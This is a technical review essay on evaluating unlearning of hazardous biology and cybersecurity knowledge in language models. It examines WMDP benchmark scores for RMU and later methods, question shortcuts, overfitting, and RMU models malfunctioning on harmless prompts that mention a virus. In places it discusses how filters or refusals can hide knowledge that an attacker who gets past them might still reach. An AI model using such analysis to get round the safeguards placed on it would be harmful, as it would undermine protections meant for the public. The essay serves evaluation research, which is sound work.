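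The trained classifier, a small layer on top of LLaMA-2-7b that sorts questions into hazardous and ordinary, came much closer to matching RMU. When the researchers trained it on the WMDP corpora, it did no better than chance on the test questions, probably because scientific articles look so unlike four-option questions. They then trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. Its biology score was within half a point of RMU's, and accuracy on virology questions barely fell. It was much weaker than RMU in cybersecurity and three points lower on MMLU. But the biology result shows that a system can match RMU's best-known score without removing any knowledge from the model, at least if its developer has questions like those in the test.

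The prompt also reveals a problem with how papers report WMDP scores. They usually mark the column with a downward arrow to show that lower is better. But a model that perfectly obeyed an instruction to answer incorrectly would score 0%, and it would need to know the right answers to avoid them. Below 25%, a falling score is a sign of knowledge, so the sensible target is 25%.

A filter can still be a good defence. Thaker and colleagues assumed users who reach the model only through an API and don't attempt jailbreaks. For such users, hiding an answer may be as good as removing it, and a filter is much easier to build. But unlearning was proposed as a way to protect the public even after an attacker had got past the outer defences, and a score that a filter can match isn't evidence of that protection. Thaker and colleagues recommended metrics that examine the weights directly, to measure what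 a method gains by changing them.

### What the successors changed

Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU keeps RMU's random vector but adapts its length to each text. Chen and colleagues instead changed which activations the vector affects. Their method, selective RMU or SRMU, compares the average activations on hazardous text, $v_f$, with those on ordinary text, $v_r$. In the version that worked best, each of the numbers at the chosen layer gets an importance of

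$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program scales these values so that the largest is 1. It then multiplies them by a list of random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and by a fixed length, and uses the result as the target. The target is therefore large for numbers that are active mainly on hazardous text and small for the rest.

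Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately. Without the importance weights, MMLU accuracy fell from 57.1% to 51.7%, so the weights seem to protect general knowledge. Replacing the random signs with random positive numbers, as in RMU, lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.4 points and raised average WMDP accuracy by 0.4 points. These changes are too small to show that the signs help.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, built something much closer to an explicit detector. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a long list of features. Most of the features are near zero, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The team picked ten features that were often active on the biology forget corpus and almost never on the biology retain corpus. When any of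 the ten became active, the program set another feature, associated with refusing requests, to a large negative value. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and, as the researchers noted, anyone who holds them can skip the step, so the method suits only closed models.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, train the model and then add a detector. They work with a quantity called energy, computed from the logits $z_v$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In its simplest form it is

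$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Large logits give low energy, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Training raises the energy on text to forget and keeps it low on text to retain. After training, a program substitutes a refusal for any response whose energy is above a threshold.

Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, though. Subtracting 10 from every logit raises the energy by 10 and leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could in principle meet the forgetting target without changing any of its answers. The trained model's WMDP scores did fall, so training must have done more than shift every logit equally, but we couldn't tell that from the energy alone.

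Another group of methods lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, to find a weakness in this approach. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever one wording loses goes to others, often paraphrases. Before unlearning, one model answered that an author writes in English "to reach a global audience". Afterwards, it answered "She mainly writes in English". The standard metrics had fallen sharply, in one case from 0.98 to 0.06, although the model still stated the fact. The paper's remedy, BS-T, also lowers the probability of the model's own most likely tokens.

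*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the weights of finished models without changing the training objective. One of its two procedures tries different mixtures of the original model and two unlearned versions. This is meant to replace some of the repeated training runs that researchers need to find good settings. On WMDP, it cut computing time by about 63%.

The table gives the main scores. The last column shows what RMU scored in the same paper, in the order biology, cybersecurity, MMLU.

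| Method | Change to the procedure | Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | RMU in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Adaptive RMU, rerun by Chen and colleagues | Vector length depends on the text | Zephyr-7B | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 28.8%, 28.0%, 56.9% |
| SRMU | Vector acts mainly on selected activations | Zephyr-7B | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% | 28.8%, 28.0%, 56.9% |
| Sparse-autoencoder clamping | Detector triggers a change in activations | Gemma-2-2B | 27.2% | not given | 53.5% (four subjects) | 31.5%, not given, 58.3% |
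| Distinguishable Deletion | Energy training, then a refusal threshold | Zephyr-7B | 25.7% | 27.4% | 52.6% | 25.6%, 28.8%, 49.4% |
| UnlearningSoup, using BS-T | Averages the weights of several models | Zephyr-7B | 25.9% (combined) | – | 54.1% | not given |

### Which figures are comparable?

Only the Adaptive RMU and SRMU rows are directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues ran both methods themselves. The clamping row differs from the others because it uses a smaller model and its MMLU figure covers only 725 questions, on history, geography, human ageing and college computer science. None of these subjects is close to virology, so the figure would leave out most of the damage RMU is known to cause.

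The remaining rows all use Zephyr-7B, but their scores may not be comparable across papers. RMU's MMLU score on that model was 57.1% in the WMDP paper, 56.9% in Chen and colleagues' rerun and 49.4% in *Distinguishable Deletion*, a gap of almost eight points. Zephyr-7B without unlearning also scores differently on WMDP-Cyber in the three papers (44.0%, 44.8% and 39.2%), so the test set-ups probably differ as well.

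Yang and colleagues beat their own rerun of RMU by about three points on MMLU, but they are 4.5 points behind the originally published RMU score. Their rerun also lowered the biology score to 25.6%, compared with 31.2% in the original, so it may be a stronger setting of RMU that does more damage. Changing the settings trades one score against the other, and a single pair of scores shows only one point on that trade-off.

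*Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* have the same lead author and report the same MMLU scores, after rounding, for five older methods, so it seems reasonable to compare their results. Two quite different methods score almost the same. Distinguishable Deletion averages 26.5% on the two WMDP parts and scores 52.6% on MMLU, while BS-T without weight averaging has a combined WMDP score of 26.6% and the same MMLU score.

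Such checks are possible only because the papers share a test, a model and a baseline. If each group had written its own questions, nobody could have noticed that RMU's MMLU score dropped eight points between papers. The shared benchmark also made it easy to recognise weak methods such as LLMU, which lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by only a few points.

### When a gap of one or two points means nothing

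For two models that guess independently on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

When two models guess at random, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points on WMDP-Bio and 1.4 on WMDP-Cyber. Their biology scores will differ by at least one point more than half the time, and by at least two points about a quarter of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of at least about 3.4 points in biology or 2.7 points in cybersecurity.

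SRMU leads RMU by 0.3 points in biology, or four questions out of 1,273, and by 0.2 points on MMLU. Its 2.2-point lead in cybersecurity is at best weak evidence of a real difference. These scores are too close to show that either method is better, though Chen and colleagues call the result state-of-the-art.

Khoriaty and colleagues gave each method a single score from 0 to 1 that rewards both removing hazardous knowledge and keeping ordinary knowledge. Their best clamping method scored 0.823 and RMU scored 0.807. Sampling error in the biology score alone amounts to about 0.04 on this scale, so again neither method is clearly better.

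*Distinguishable Deletion* reports biology scores between 25.5% and 27.4% for seven methods, with ranges of about 1.5 points on either side. One of them is a basic method from early 2024 that only lowers the probability of the forget text and trains on the retain text. Biology accuracy can no longer rank these methods. Their MMLU scores differ much more, from 44.4% to 52.6%, so the comparison now in effect depends on how much general knowledge each method preserves.

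Chen and colleagues did find a large difference when they made the task harder by replacing Wikitext, the usual retain corpus, with ordinary text from the same field as the forget corpus. SRMU then scored 38.3% in biology, compared with 48.5% for RMU and 49.3% for Adaptive RMU, at similar MMLU scores. With this many questions, a ten-point gap is about five standard errors.

But all three methods removed far less hazardous knowledge than they had with Wikitext, and they lowered MMLU accuracy more. The familiar near-chance scores therefore depend on a retain corpus that is easy to tell apart from the hazardous text. Researchers who want good scores on WMDP and MMLU have an incentive to use Wikitext, even though developers who want a model to keep its knowledge of ordinary virology need the harder version of the task.

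### Fitting the test

A method can also score well by fitting these particular questions. In biology, methods train on a forget corpus made up of the papers from which the experts wrote the questions. In the worst case, a method might disrupt a model's knowledge of those papers and leave its knowledge of the rest of the subject intact.

There is some evidence against this worst case. The cybersecurity corpus matches its questions only by topic, yet RMU removed about the same share of known answers there as in biology. Pal and colleagues found more evidence in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025). A coreset is a small subset of a dataset that gives about the same result as the whole. They ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with random samples of 1%, 5% and 10% of the biology forget corpus. With enough passes over the sample, unlearning worked about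 as well as with the full corpus, and the model kept its other abilities about as well.

If a random 1% of the papers is enough, most of them never appear in training, so RMU must rely on something the papers have in common, such as their subject or vocabulary. That rules out memorisation of the exam's sources, but it also fits the detector account, because learning to recognise a topic takes far fewer examples than covering everything written about it. The usual training schedule may partly explain why 1% is enough. Chen and colleagues trained for 150 steps with four texts at a time, so a run like theirs uses at most about 600 hazardous texts, however large the corpus is.

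In the coreset result, a hundredth of the corpus gives the same score as all of it, so a good score also can't show whether a method has removed the content of any particular paper.

Researchers can also fit their methods to the test by using it to choose settings. WMDP has no separate practice questions for hazardous knowledge, and its creators compared settings on the same tests they reported. Later groups had a practical reason to do the same. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues found on TOFU that training loss kept moving in one direction while the balance of forgetting and retention improved and then worsened. The loss therefore doesn't show when to stop training, and the easiest way to find out is to run the test.

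Reporting only the lowest of many scores makes an unlearning method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues tried about 17 values for the length of the vector. If 17 models guessed independently at random on WMDP-Bio, their lowest score would average 22.8%, even though each model's expected score is 25%.

*UnlearningSoup* is a more realistic case. WMDP has no quick substitute for the full evaluation, so Yang and colleagues used it throughout their search, apparently on the same questions as in their final results. Mixing three models lowered the combined WMDP score by 0.7 to 1.4 points, depending on the unlearning method. Picking the lowest-scoring of six independent models near chance would lower the score by about one point through luck alone. Their mixtures weren't independent, so the bias is probably smaller, but the forgetting gains are still unconvincing. The MMLU gains, which reach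 almost five points, are too large to explain this way.

The clearest case of overfitting is Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), another method from 2024. ECO trains a classifier to recognise questions about the material to be forgotten, then corrupts the model's input when the classifier flags one. Its developers reported state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks, including WMDP. Thaker and colleagues found that, in the first version of the paper, the developers had trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions rather than the forget corpus.

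The classifier hadn't learned much about weapons either. The testing program puts a line naming the topic before each question, and the MMLU topics generally contained the word "college", as in "college biology", while the WMDP topics did not. The classifier used this difference to sort the questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than a coin toss. A user's question would not come with that line, so the classifier would have been useless in practice.

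Even careful researchers have no definition of success apart from the test. With TOFU, they can at least compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the facts. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, and the texts that come with it may not have been in Zephyr-7B's training data.

WMDP treats RMU's effect on virology as damage because virology is among the subjects to retain. But a model that had never seen the hazardous papers might also know less ordinary virology, and nobody can say how much less without retraining a copy that excludes them. When the aim is this loosely specified, the questions become the only definition of what to forget, so a method that fits the questions meets that definition.

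Thaker and colleagues recommended that benchmarks include unseen questions in several formats and specify exactly which data a method should remove. They also suggested starting with knowledge that researchers have added by fine-tuning, which would make it practical to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without that knowledge. This would give cleaner results on a less realistic problem, because the knowledge that worries people came from the original training. They did not blame the benchmark's creators and acknowledged the thought that had gone into the existing tests.

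Beyond two good scores, the WMDP team wanted later methods to be more precise, sparing ordinary knowledge close to the hazardous kind, and to hold up better when someone fine-tunes the model. The average MMLU score is a poor measure of precision because it hides most of the damage to nearby subjects such as virology, yet the main results for SRMU and Distinguishable Deletion don't report a separate virology score.

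Neither score measures how durable the unlearning is. Some groups did build methods to resist relearning, but among the successors compared here, relearning was at most a side test. The main robustness experiments in *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* covered relearning, jailbreaks and questions in other languages. Both papers ran these experiments on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, so the results show how well a model avoids recalling fictional authors rather than hazardous biology.

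## Do the questions measure hazardous knowledge?

A WMDP score is evidence of how dangerous a model is only if the score reflects whether the model knows the answers, models that know the answers also tend to know related dangerous material, and that material would help someone in practice. Studies since 2025 have found weaknesses in all three assumptions. These weaknesses undermine comparisons between unlearning methods more than comparisons between ordinary models.

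### Shortcuts in the biology questions

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. If we assume that test-takers guess at random whenever they don't know an answer, someone with that score would seem to know 28% of the answers.

An invented question shows how this happens:

> Why do many people warm a teapot before making black tea?
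>
> A. To sweeten the tea.
> B. To keep the water hot for longer, so that the leaves release more flavour.
> C. To remove the caffeine.
> D. To clean the spout.

The answer is B, which a reader could probably guess without seeing the question because it is the longest option and the only one that gives a reason. Question writers easily fall into this pattern because they add detail to make the correct answer indisputable and have less reason to work on the wrong ones.

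To find such questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) only the four options and asked them to choose. The models were right 55%, 51% and 50% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, or 32% of WMDP-Bio. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions, so the models must have been responding to much the same cues. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama 3.3, whose reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP came out.

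The team dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a cleaned set. The cleaned set still contains some questions that a model can guess from the options, because the team dropped a question only when all three models got it right. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 would score about 34% on the cleaned set, and the other two models would score 29% and 27%, close to chance.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version, known as a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The program runs the model four times per question, each time with a different answer after the question, and records the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. An answer $a$ with $n$ tokens gets the score

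$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

and the program picks the answer with the highest score. Dividing by $n$ stops short answers from winning automatically. Suppose that a two-token answer has a probability of 0.2 per token and a ten-token answer has 0.5 per token. The short answer as a whole is about 40 times more probable (0.04 against 0.001), but the long one has the higher average and wins.

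In the teapot question, a model could no longer pick B just because it looks better than the other options. The format reduces shortcuts but doesn't rule them out, because a phrase that is common in the training text might still score well even if it is wrong. The team removed 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with an "all of the above" option, which left 1,076.

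The table gives scores for several small models. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained the first three from scratch, one on unfiltered text and two on text with documents on dual-use biology filtered out.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | Cleaned set (868) | Fill-in (1,076) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered, 6.9B | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
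| Weak filter, 6.9B | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter, 6.9B | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Every model does worse on the cleaned set and worse again on the fill-in questions. Llama 3.1 loses 26 points between the first column and the last. Some of those lost points reflected real knowledge, since a model with partial knowledge can rule out wrong options, which the fill-in format doesn't allow.

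The filtered models' results are the most relevant to unlearning. Their scores on the fill-in questions are indistinguishable from guessing, yet they score about 40% on the full set. A working model that never learned the subject can therefore score well above 25% on the usual test. RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 31%, and some later methods reach 26%. The comparison is rough because Zephyr-7B is a different model, but it calls into question treating 25% as the score of a model that lacks the knowledge, since a model at 25% has also stopped benefiting from the shortcuts.

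Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, both gained about two points on the cleaned set, so the gap between them remained.

Some of the 405 questions the team discarded may not deserve the label "shortcut", because someone who knows virology might recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the discarded questions but by only 8.5 on the rest. The remaining questions are harder, so accuracy on them had less room to fall, but the 24-point drop suggests that biological knowledge helped with many of the discarded questions.

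In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology forget corpus with false content, then mixed the result into the training text. They hoped this would make the filtered models more resistant to learning the real facts, but it often raised the models' scores. Since the false text couldn't have taught the correct answers, they suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

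### When the model has to write an answer

Multiple-choice scores also don't measure what an unlearned model writes. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in 2025 and now due in conference proceedings) compared 12 unlearning methods on both multiple-choice accuracy and written answers. The study applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the biology forget corpus. It scored written answers by entailment, the share of answers from which the correct answer follows, according to a separate language model.

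The original model's entailment score of 0.70 fell to 0.16 after RMU and to 0.02 after NPO (negative preference optimization, which makes the forget text less probable than under the original model). RMU and NPO scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 27% and 28%. The highest entailment score after unlearning, 0.38, came from ELM, which trains a model to write like one prompted to act as a novice. Two other judge models produced similar results.

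These figures may not measure how much knowledge each method left behind, because the prompt seems to have still listed the answer options. In the one example that Fan and colleagues print, the original model starts its written answer with an option letter. If the options were listed, a model that copied one out at random would score about 0.25, so RMU's 0.16 doesn't show that it kept any knowledge. ELM's 0.38 is too high to come from random copying.

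NPO's near-zero score is no better evidence of forgetting. In the printed example, the NPO model keeps repeating a meaningless fragment. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had pushed the logits of all four answer letters to similarly low values, so its wrong letter came from general disruption.

They repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another developer. They also added two tests that require written answers, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

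| Test on Qwen2.5-14B | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---:|---:|
| WMDP multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP entailment score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval | 14% | 45% |

Two methods score within a few points of each other on WMDP and MMLU, but one of the resulting models can no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems in the test. A paper that reported only WMDP and MMLU would miss this loss. Open-ended testing doesn't always make RMU, the standard baseline, look worse. On the combined ranking for Llama-3-8B, which also counts written answers and general abilities, RMU had the best balance of the 12 methods.

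Methods that train a model to decline questions show the opposite pattern. They did worse than the others on multiple choice, where a model cannot decline. Yet IDK+AP, which trains the model to reply with variations on "I don't know", had an entailment score of only 0.07. That low score reflects what the model writes, and an attacker who got past the refusal might still find the knowledge.

### Testing the metrics themselves

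With so many scores in use, researchers need a way to tell which ones track knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, the paper behind the toolkit of that name, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They trained 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on selected facts about TOFU's invented authors, presented in varied forms, and another 30 on similar text without those facts.

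A good metric should give higher scores to models that learned the facts. Dorna and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge outscores a randomly chosen model without it. A useless metric gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. ROUGE, a common metric that counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, got 0.79, so it ranked the model without the knowledge higher in about one pair in five. An answer can share many words with the reference and still get the one important fact wrong.

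They also tested whether a metric's results held up after the model was changed. ROUGE scored well, at 0.93, when they stored the weights at lower precision, but poorly, at 0.48, when they trained the models on the forgotten facts again. Many models that ROUGE had rated as unlearned picked the facts up faster than a model that had never seen them, so they probably still held traces of the knowledge.

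These results don't transfer directly to WMDP, which uses other metrics and has no matching set of models with and without the knowledge. The closest are the filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues, who suggested using them as a test bed for unlearning. A fill-in (cloze) format isn't certain to be more faithful either. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar check on 13 metrics for a model that handles both images and text, and found that cloze and classification questions were relatively poor at separating models with the knowledge from models without it.

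### Does the forget corpus contain the answers?

Even a perfect measure of whether a model knows the answers wouldn't show how much it knows about the dangerous material nearby. The only direct evidence on this is the WMDP team's private check on 122 withheld biology questions. Outsiders can examine the related question of how well the text used for unlearning matches the public questions. If removing the content of that text doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer those questions, there is little reason to expect it to remove knowledge of material further away.

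In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched the matching forget corpus for words from each correct answer. They used only words of at least seven letters, left out very common ones, and recorded a match if any remaining word appeared anywhere in the corpus. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Sharing a word with the corpus is weak evidence that a question tests knowledge found there, so they read the first five cybersecurity matches. Four were coincidental. In one, "address" meant a memory location in the answer but a network device's identifier in the corpus. Another question required the model to work out what a program would print, which no document in the corpus could have supplied. The fifth match was real, but the corpus taught a closely related command, so a model would have had to generalise from it.

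From this, Hu and colleagues estimated that the corpus covers about 10–15% of WMDP-Cyber, but five examples are too few for such a precise estimate. One real match in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, so the corpus could cover anywhere from almost none to a third of the questions. Coverage could even exceed 46.1%, which Hu and colleagues describe as a strict upper limit, because the search misses answers made up of short words and passages that express the same fact differently. They didn't inspect any biology matches. A high figure is expected there from a corpus that includes the questions' source papers, but long technical words recur across biology papers, so some of those matches are probably coincidences too.

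The general point holds despite these doubts, and it is a serious problem for precise methods. Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, selects the half of the tokens in each forget text that the model predicts least well, such as names, dates and technical terms. It trains the model to stop predicting those tokens and leaves its other predictions alone, so it cannot target a fact that never appears in the corpus. SHRED lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by only about three to five points, compared with 16 for RMU.

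RMU doesn't have this problem because it disrupts the whole subject, which is probably why it needed only a small sample of the biology papers. A method can therefore score well on WMDP-Cyber by disabling a subject, but gains little from removing exactly what the corpus contains. Hu and colleagues concluded that it measures ability in a domain and excluded WMDP from their main comparison.

They also claim that the benchmark assumes the tested knowledge came from the forget corpus. Li and colleagues made no such assumption for cybersecurity, where they matched the texts to the questions only by topic and wanted methods to generalise beyond those texts. By that standard, SHRED's low score on WMDP-Cyber is fair. But whether removing the public answers also removes the dangerous material then depends on the method. A method that disables most of a model's knowledge of virology will probably remove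 the dangerous parts too. A more precise method might remove everything in the corpus, including the answers to many biology questions, but leave dangerous facts that appear elsewhere.

The same caution applies to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter's terms came from the biology forget corpus, so the models' near-chance fill-in scores are stronger evidence about subjects close to the papers in that corpus than about other subjects.

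### From knowledge to laboratory work

WMDP-Bio tests recall, while newer tests come closer to practical work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues released in 2025, uses harder questions that combine text and images. But experts still wrote its questions in technical language, and a model still answers them on its own.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A randomly chosen 77 had access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that stand in for reverse genetics, the virus-building techniques that WMDP-Bio also covers. The tasks used harmless materials,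 and assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Test | Who or what is tested | Task | What a high result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | A model | Choose one of four options | The model knows facts near hazardous material |
| VCT | A model | Answer expert questions with text and images | The model can handle specialised virology problems |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices, with or without models | Carry out laboratory procedures | Access to models makes novices more successful |

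Participants in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their VCT results. Even so, four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group also tended to get further into the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

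So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The participants' records suggest why the models' knowledge helped them so little. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and a novice may not know enough to spot such mistakes or ask a better question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells.

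The difference between the trial's two groups is also roughly the most that unlearning could have prevented for these novices and tasks. The internet group had no help from models, and removing all the relevant knowledge from the models would at most have lowered the other group's performance to about the same level. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, since models and users are both improving. A trained biologist might also gain more from the same models than a novice does.

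A model can also be useful without having the knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and found that their filtered models did well when given the abstracts in the prompt, despite never having learned the subject. They noted that an attacker with a search engine could read such a paper directly, so a model's help may add little in that case.

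### Is it enough to rank models correctly?

A defender of WMDP could accept much of this and reply that a proxy only needs to rank models or methods correctly, even if its scores are inaccurate.

For ordinary models, the evidence mostly supports this reply. O'Brien and colleagues tested seven unfiltered models, the five in the table and two instruction-tuned variants. These models rank in the same order on the cleaned set as on the full set, so the shortcuts inflated every score without changing the ranking. On the fill-in questions, three pairs of adjacent models swap places, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. The sizes of the gaps between models are less reliable. For example, Gemma-3 4B leads the team's unfiltered model by eight points on the full set but is level with it on the fill-in set.

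The tie between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 at about 90% suggests that the biology questions can no longer even separate the strongest models, though two models from one developer are a small sample. Cleaning the set wouldn't help much. Even if all of Grok 4.6's mistakes were among the 868 questions that remain after cleaning, it would still score 85% on them. WMDP-Cyber did separate the two models, though scores on it are now close to the same ceiling. The fill-in version may leave more room to separate models, since the best small model reached only 50%, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't try it on frontier models.

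The reply fails for unlearning methods, which most researchers use WMDP to compare. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a close relative of RMU. Circuit breaking looked slightly better on the cleaned multiple-choice questions, while filtering looked slightly better on the fill-in ones. Fan and colleagues found that RMU scored about the same on WMDP as a method that ruined the model's writing. If Hu and colleagues are right about the cybersecurity corpus, the cybersecurity ranking partly reflects how much of the subject a method disables.

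This difference makes sense because ordinary training tends to raise recall, test-taking skill and fluency together, so a measure of almost any one of them can indicate the others. Unlearning can change one and leave the rest, and it acts directly on whatever the benchmark measures. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly after ordinary training but become unreliable after unlearning.

Even with a correct ranking of models, a developer would need some idea of how much practical help a given score represents to judge whether a model is safe to release. Hong and colleagues' trial can't provide that, or show whether a model with a higher WMDP or VCT score helps a novice more, because participants were free to switch between models.

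## Does an RMU model lack the knowledge or malfunction on the subject?

RMU models malfunction when words from the hazardous subject appear, even in questions unrelated to weapons. When researchers replaced one wrong answer in ordinary exam questions with the name of a virus, an RMU version of Zephyr-7B lost most of its accuracy above random guessing. A malfunction like this could produce a low WMDP score without any loss of knowledge, though it doesn't rule out such a loss.

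### What each explanation predicts

Suppose someone asks a model how restaurants changed their menus after SARS-CoV-2 closed their dining rooms. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology but otherwise works normally can still answer, because the question is about restaurants. At worst, it doesn't recognise the name and has to infer from the context that something closed the dining rooms. But if the name triggers the large vector that RMU trains a model to add, the later layers lose the information about restaurants as well as the virus, and the answer should be poor.

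An RMU model may score near 25% on WMDP because it lacks the knowledge or because it malfunctions whenever the subject comes up. It may also have lost some facts and malfunction as well. Only the malfunction explanation predicts a large drop in accuracy on harmless questions that contain a hazardous word.

### A virus among the wrong answers

Thaker and colleagues ran a similar test on MMLU questions. In each question, they replaced one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning. They left out 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT" because the virus might have been an acceptable answer.

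This change should make a question slightly easier, because an absurd option replaces a plausible wrong one. The original Zephyr-7B's accuracy did generally rise. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 points in college biology. Its published scores were 57.1% and 63.2%, so these drops leave it at roughly 29% and 33%. The drops in college chemistry and virology were smaller, but the model was already scoring near chance in virology, so its accuracy there had little room to fall.

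Ignorance alone seems unlikely to explain the fall from 57% to 29%. A model that didn't recognise the name might choose the strange option, but to fall that far it would have to do so on about half the questions it used to get right, including questions on law and history. The accuracies alone can't exclude this, because they don't show which wrong options the model chose. A stronger control would be to give the same questions to a model that never learned the subject, such as one of the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues trained.

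Thaker and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist it. The resulting model's MMLU score stayed close to the original Zephyr-7B's on unmodified questions, but with the virus among the options, it did worse than random guessing in every category they reported. In this case at least, a method meant to make unlearning more robust also made the model more fragile on harmless questions.

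The term "SARS-CoV-2" may be close to a worst case. Wikitext, the usual retain corpus, dates from 2016, and the virus got its name in 2020, so the retain loss never penalised RMU for disrupting text that contains the term. The name of an older virus, which Wikipedia articles mention in harmless contexts, might do less damage. The experiment used one term and one base model, so it shows that the malfunction exists but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

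### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues did a related experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They joined two questions into one prompt, the first about an author the model should have forgotten and the second about one it should remember. They did not run this test on RMU or WMDP, but they could compare the TOFU results with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. In the example they print, the retrained model invented a wrong answer about the first author and answered correctly about the second.

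The unlearned models failed to do this. One, trained to prefer refusals, gave a single reply to both questions: "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO's classifier labeled the example harmless, so the model answered both questions correctly, including the one about the forgotten author. More often, ECO treated the whole prompt as forbidden. Both methods did well on questions about the remembered author alone, but much worse when the same question was paired with one about a forgotten author.

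Gradient ascent, which makes the forget text less probable, answered questions about the remembered author about equally well in both cases. It started from a lower level, so it looks weaker on the usual test. That test favours methods that sort a whole prompt into one of two classes, but the paired questions penalise them.

### Cutting off the input

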